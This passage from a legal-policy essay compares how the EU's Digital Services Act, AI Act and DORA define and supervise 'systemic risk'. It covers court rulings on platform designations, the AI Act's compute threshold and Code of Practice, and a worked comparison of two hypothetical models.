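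The General Court has been less deferential to the Commission over supervisory fees. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* describes how the court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions rather than in a general rule. The Commission has appealed.

### Other challenges and the appeals

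Five other platforms have challenged their designations. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that a user count is a poor way to find platforms that pose systemic risks. It lost in September 2025, two months before Amazon, and has appealed. The court confirmed that people who only look at a platform's content count as users. It accepted that some platforms might overestimate their numbers as a result, but considered this harmless because designation depends only on whether a platform reaches the threshold.

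In February 2026 the court removed the cases of two pornography sites, XNXX and XVideos, from its register without ruling on them. Pornhub's case was still pending when Garot wrote. A fourth site, Stripchat, got a judgment on 14 October 2026, although the Commission had ended its designation in May 2025. According to the headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), the court found that the company still had an interest in a ruling. The issues included legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* reports that the court dismissed the action.

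Amazon appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, as Tar (2026) reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. Peers (2026) recounts in *Digital Services Act* that Amazon had earlier won a temporary delay of its duty to publish information about advertisers, but the Court of Justice overturned the delay after the Commission appealed.

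The Commission also appealed, even though it had won. According to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026), its appeal, case C-47/26 P, concerns the plea of illegality. This plea lets a company challenging a decision also attack the law on which the decision rests. Before the General Court, the Commission had argued that Amazon was really challenging the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which were not the legal basis for its designation. The General Court answered that the designation applied Article 33(1), so the designation would be invalid if that rule were unlawful.

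If the Court of Justice agrees with the Commission, Amazon's store will remain designated. But the General Court's interpretation of "systemic" in paragraph 70 would lose much of its authority, because that court would have had no reason to consider Amazon's comparison with banks.

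## The AI Act's models "with systemic risk"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, was "high-risk", and its provider had to meet a list of safety requirements. "Systemic risk" was not one of the categories. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that supplied only the underlying model had little to do beyond cooperating with whoever built the finished system.

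Tying rules to an AI system's use suited models with one task. A general-purpose model can write code, give medical advice and rank job applicants, so it has no single use. The Council, where national governments negotiate, still tied the rules to high-risk uses in the position it adopted in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A provider could avoid the rules by banning those uses in its terms. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the providers of "foundation models", then a common name for large general-purpose models.

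### From the DSA or from finance?

Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a think-tank paper written during the negotiations, had already proposed heavier duties for "systemically important" foundation models. The phrase is familiar from bank regulation, but the paper cites the DSA's treatment of very large platforms as its precedent.

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and wrote the compromise texts. Its October note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covered "very capable foundation models" and general-purpose AI "used at scale". According to an industry statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), one tier of the plan depended on computing power and another on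 wide use. Spain also wanted a register of outside experts who would test models, an idea based on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", who report illegal content. It suggested a levy on providers to pay for supervision, much like the fees charged under the DSA and by the European Central Bank, but the final Act does not include one.

France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for the models themselves. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that they preferred a code of conduct, with penalties only for repeated breaches. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that included codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes the split between ordinary and systemic models as "probably borrowed" from the DSA.

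A second Spanish note, with the same title as the first, followed on 28 November and contained a draft legal definition. It defined "systemic risk at Union level" partly by its "serious negative impact on products, capital and services" (Council of the European Union, 2023). This wording slightly resembles the EU's financial definition, which refers to the internal market and the real economy, but the resemblance is weak evidence of a link because much EU legislation rests on the internal market. The draft recitals on general-purpose models explain at length how the new rules fit with the DSA but name no banking law.

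The negotiating texts therefore point to the DSA and do not mention any direct borrowing from finance. Kutterer also finds the DSA's structure in the final deal, which places light duties on every provider and heavier ones on a few. A direct link to finance remains possible, because the Commission had not published its own drafts when Kutterer wrote. If bank supervision influenced the AI Act, it most likely did so through the DSA, and the DSA's own borrowing from finance is only an inference.

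### The definition

Under Article 3(65) of the final Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The word "specific" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. If it excluded every harm that weaker models can also cause, few harms would count as systemic risks. Kutterer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed bias, disinformation, help with weapons and many other risks, and that most of them had already appeared in smaller models.

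Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law must mean the level of risk, not the kind. If the newest models give a would-be bioterrorist far more help than older ones do, the risk is specific to the newest models. But if old and new models discriminate against job applicants equally often, the risk is not systemic, however many applicants lose out. They think this is the correct reading of a badly designed rule. They add that the standard changes over time, because a model can drop out of the "most advanced" group while people use it exactly as before. The fixed computing threshold reduces that problem, since a model trained with more than 10^25 operations stays above the threshold when better models arrive.

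The DSA has no equivalent to the AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk have an impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues worry that this requirement could sideline harms with no obvious market effect, such as discrimination, and argue for reading it broadly. Palumbo, in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, doubts that the difference matters much, because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. The Act's definition lists harm to fundamental rights as one way to affect the market, which favours the broad reading.

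The value chain is the part of the definition closest to contagion. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on a model and sells it to hundreds of employers, a bias in the model affects hiring at all of them. In banking terms, this is closer to a common exposure than to a chain of failures, because the employers all depend on the same model and each can be harmed without another failing first.

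Article 3(65) does not require a breakdown in a system of connected firms. A model can follow its user's instructions perfectly and still help shut down a hospital's computers. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, says that systemic risk in finance comes from failures inside a system, while the risks of AI models also arise from their contact with society. This slightly overstates the contrast, because outside shocks can also set off financial crises, though only by disrupting the financial system.

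### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this. Kutterer traces this right to the Digital Markets Act. A platform that disputes its designation under the DSA has to go to court.

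Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model itself:

- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data and the amount of computation
- the types of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users
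- the number of registered end-users

Carey gives a threshold of one million for end-users, but the annex sets no figure.

Negotiators discussed computing thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25, according to Kutterer. The day after the deal, Hacker (2023) objected that this was too high because only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded it. He wanted 10^24, which would also have covered GPT-3.5 and the models behind Claude and Bard. According to Carey, about 25 models had passed 10^25 by 2025.

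The threshold is still 10^25, although the Commission may change it by delegated act. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Broughton Micova and Calef's report on the DSA, warns that computation may soon be a poor guide to risk. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that it can gain much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. Even so, before release a provider can estimate computation much more easily than the harm a model might do.

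### What providers have to do

Article 55 requires providers in this category to test their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The article does not include the DSA's requirement for a yearly independent audit. Neither Article 55 nor the DSA contains anything resembling a capital surcharge or a resolution plan.

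The duties are broad, so much depends on the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance. It names four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this requirement will achieve much, because the Code concentrates on the four named risks. Carey, who wrote about an earlier draft, attributes this focus to who took part in the drafting. Developers have most of the expertise, so the risks that remain tend to be those that engineers can measure.

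None of the four depends on connections between firms. Under the Code, compounding effects, where one harm sets off others, can contribute to a systemic risk but are not required.

The duties have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have two more years to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It alone supervises these providers. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale or impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

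The 2026 amendments to the Act grew out of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal did not change the computing threshold. Hacker and colleagues note that its recital 15 leaves advance checks on AI built into very large platforms to the Commission's DSA team. This would link the two laws more closely.

### Two models, two rankings

Suppose a laboratory trains Model X with 3×10^25 operations and offers it to 40 companies. Another firm trains Model Y with 5×10^24 operations, a sixth as many, and 12,000 companies build it into their products. The Basel Committee scores a bank by its share of the total for a sample of banks. The table scores X and Y the same way, assuming that the models in the sample have 80,000 business users in total, 20,000 of whom would need more than a month to switch to another model.

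| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation, as a multiple of the threshold | 3 | 0.5 |
| Does the Act presume high-impact capabilities? | Yes | No |
| Business users | 40 | 12,000 |
| Share of all business users (interconnectedness) | 0.05% | 15% |
| Users who would need over a month to switch | 20 | 4,000 |
| Share of all such users (substitutability) | 0.1% | 20% |

The Act puts X in the category unless its provider can prove that it poses no systemic risk, and leaves Y out unless the Commission designates it. A bank supervisor would worry far more about Y, because if it failed or gave bad answers, thousands of companies would have the same problem on the same day.

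The Spanish draft of 28 November 2023 would have classified X and Y the same way as the bank supervisor. It set the computing threshold at 10^26, which X does not reach, and made having 10,000 business users a separate ground for classification, which Y meets. Nine days later, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) described a text that lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 and made the number of business users one criterion in an annex.

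Annex XIII closes only part of the gap. Y has 12,000 business users, so its reach is not in doubt, but reach is one of several criteria and is not enough by itself to classify a model as having systemic risk. The Commission could argue that Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact" alone. Y's provider would answer that Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which Y lacks. The provider would have a reasonable case, since Hacker and colleagues also consider such capabilities necessary.

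The annex also counts users without measuring how much they depend on the model. Ten thousand shops meet the threshold even if they could replace their chatbot in an afternoon, while 500 hospitals do not, even if they would need months to replace a diagnostic tool. It is unclear whether the annex counts companies that use Y without registering, for instance because they bought a product that contains it.

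### Connections or capabilities

Hacker and colleagues make this criticism more generally. They argue that research on financial systemic risk concentrates on interactions, while the AI Act defines the risk by the capabilities of single models. This definition can therefore leave out the risk that several models fail in the same way because they were trained on similar data. It can also leave out risks that come from combining a model with a platform. Their example is the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X.

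They think the DSA does better than the AI Act, mainly because it does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced services or to effects on the market. That is a good argument about the range of harms, but a weaker one about interactions between platforms, since the DSA does not require anyone to model how a failure would spread from one to another.

The reply is that a very capable model can do enormous harm without connections between firms. If one of Model X's 40 customers used it to design a dangerous virus, the disease would spread from person to person, and the number of business users would hardly matter. Palumbo likewise infers from the Act's emphasis on capabilities that a model with few customers can pose a systemic risk. This fits the General Court's judgment in Amazon's case, which did not require links between companies.

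The reply justifies regulating X but not leaving Y out. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), because a virus that one customer designs does not obviously spread along the value chain. The Code of Practice avoids this difficulty by always treating biological weapons as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk broadly and use a separate threshold to decide which providers have the extra duties.

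Carey sees the term mainly as a "proxy for uncertainty". Legislators did not know what general-purpose models would do, so they chose a flexible category and left its content to the Commission, the Code and the providers. Carey objects that the thresholds are based on past models and will need constant revision. Bank supervisors also revise their lists and indicators, so revision alone is not a serious flaw. It matters more that supervisors can check their indicators against past bank failures, while most of the harms in the Code have yet to happen on a large scale. Kutterer reaches a similar view from the text, calling the definitions circular and finding no common method for deciding when a model's risk becomes systemic.

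Palumbo sees more order, finding one regulatory approach in the DSA and the AI Act because both aim to protect social systems and both leave companies to balance conflicting public interests under the Commission's supervision. Recital 118 of the AI Act supports this. When a very large platform builds in a model, compliance with the DSA's risk rules is presumed to be enough, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. But the two laws are more alike in how they supervise companies than in the risks they address, since three of the Code's four named risks (weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks) are far from the DSA's main concerns.

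### Where financial systemic risk comes in

EU law has a test that would rank Model Y above Model X, though only for the financial sector. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) of 2022 lets the EU's financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as "critical". The authorities consider what a supplier's failure would do to financial services, how many systemically important institutions rely on it, whether those institutions need it for essential functions and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated the first 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If enough large banks used Model Y to check payments, its supplier could also be designated, however little computation was used to train the model.

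The AI Act deals with finance mostly through its effects on individuals. Hacker and colleagues cite Keller, Pereira and Pires, who studied the 2021 proposal and AI in finance, for the view that the Act's concepts of risk don't extend to the whole system. For example, the proposal classed credit scoring as high-risk because a biased scoring model could unfairly deny someone a loan. A macroprudential supervisor would also ask whether many banks used the same model and were making the same bad loans.

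AI can also threaten financial stability through companies' borrowing to build it. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. Suppose a developer borrows €50 billion for data centres, earns less than it expected and defaults. Its lenders take losses and lend less to other businesses, as Bank C did after Bank B failed. This is systemic risk in the original sense, and it could happen even if every model worked safely. The AI Act does not address it. A provider's debts do not affect whether its model is designated, and a company that borrows to build data centres but trains no models is outside the category.
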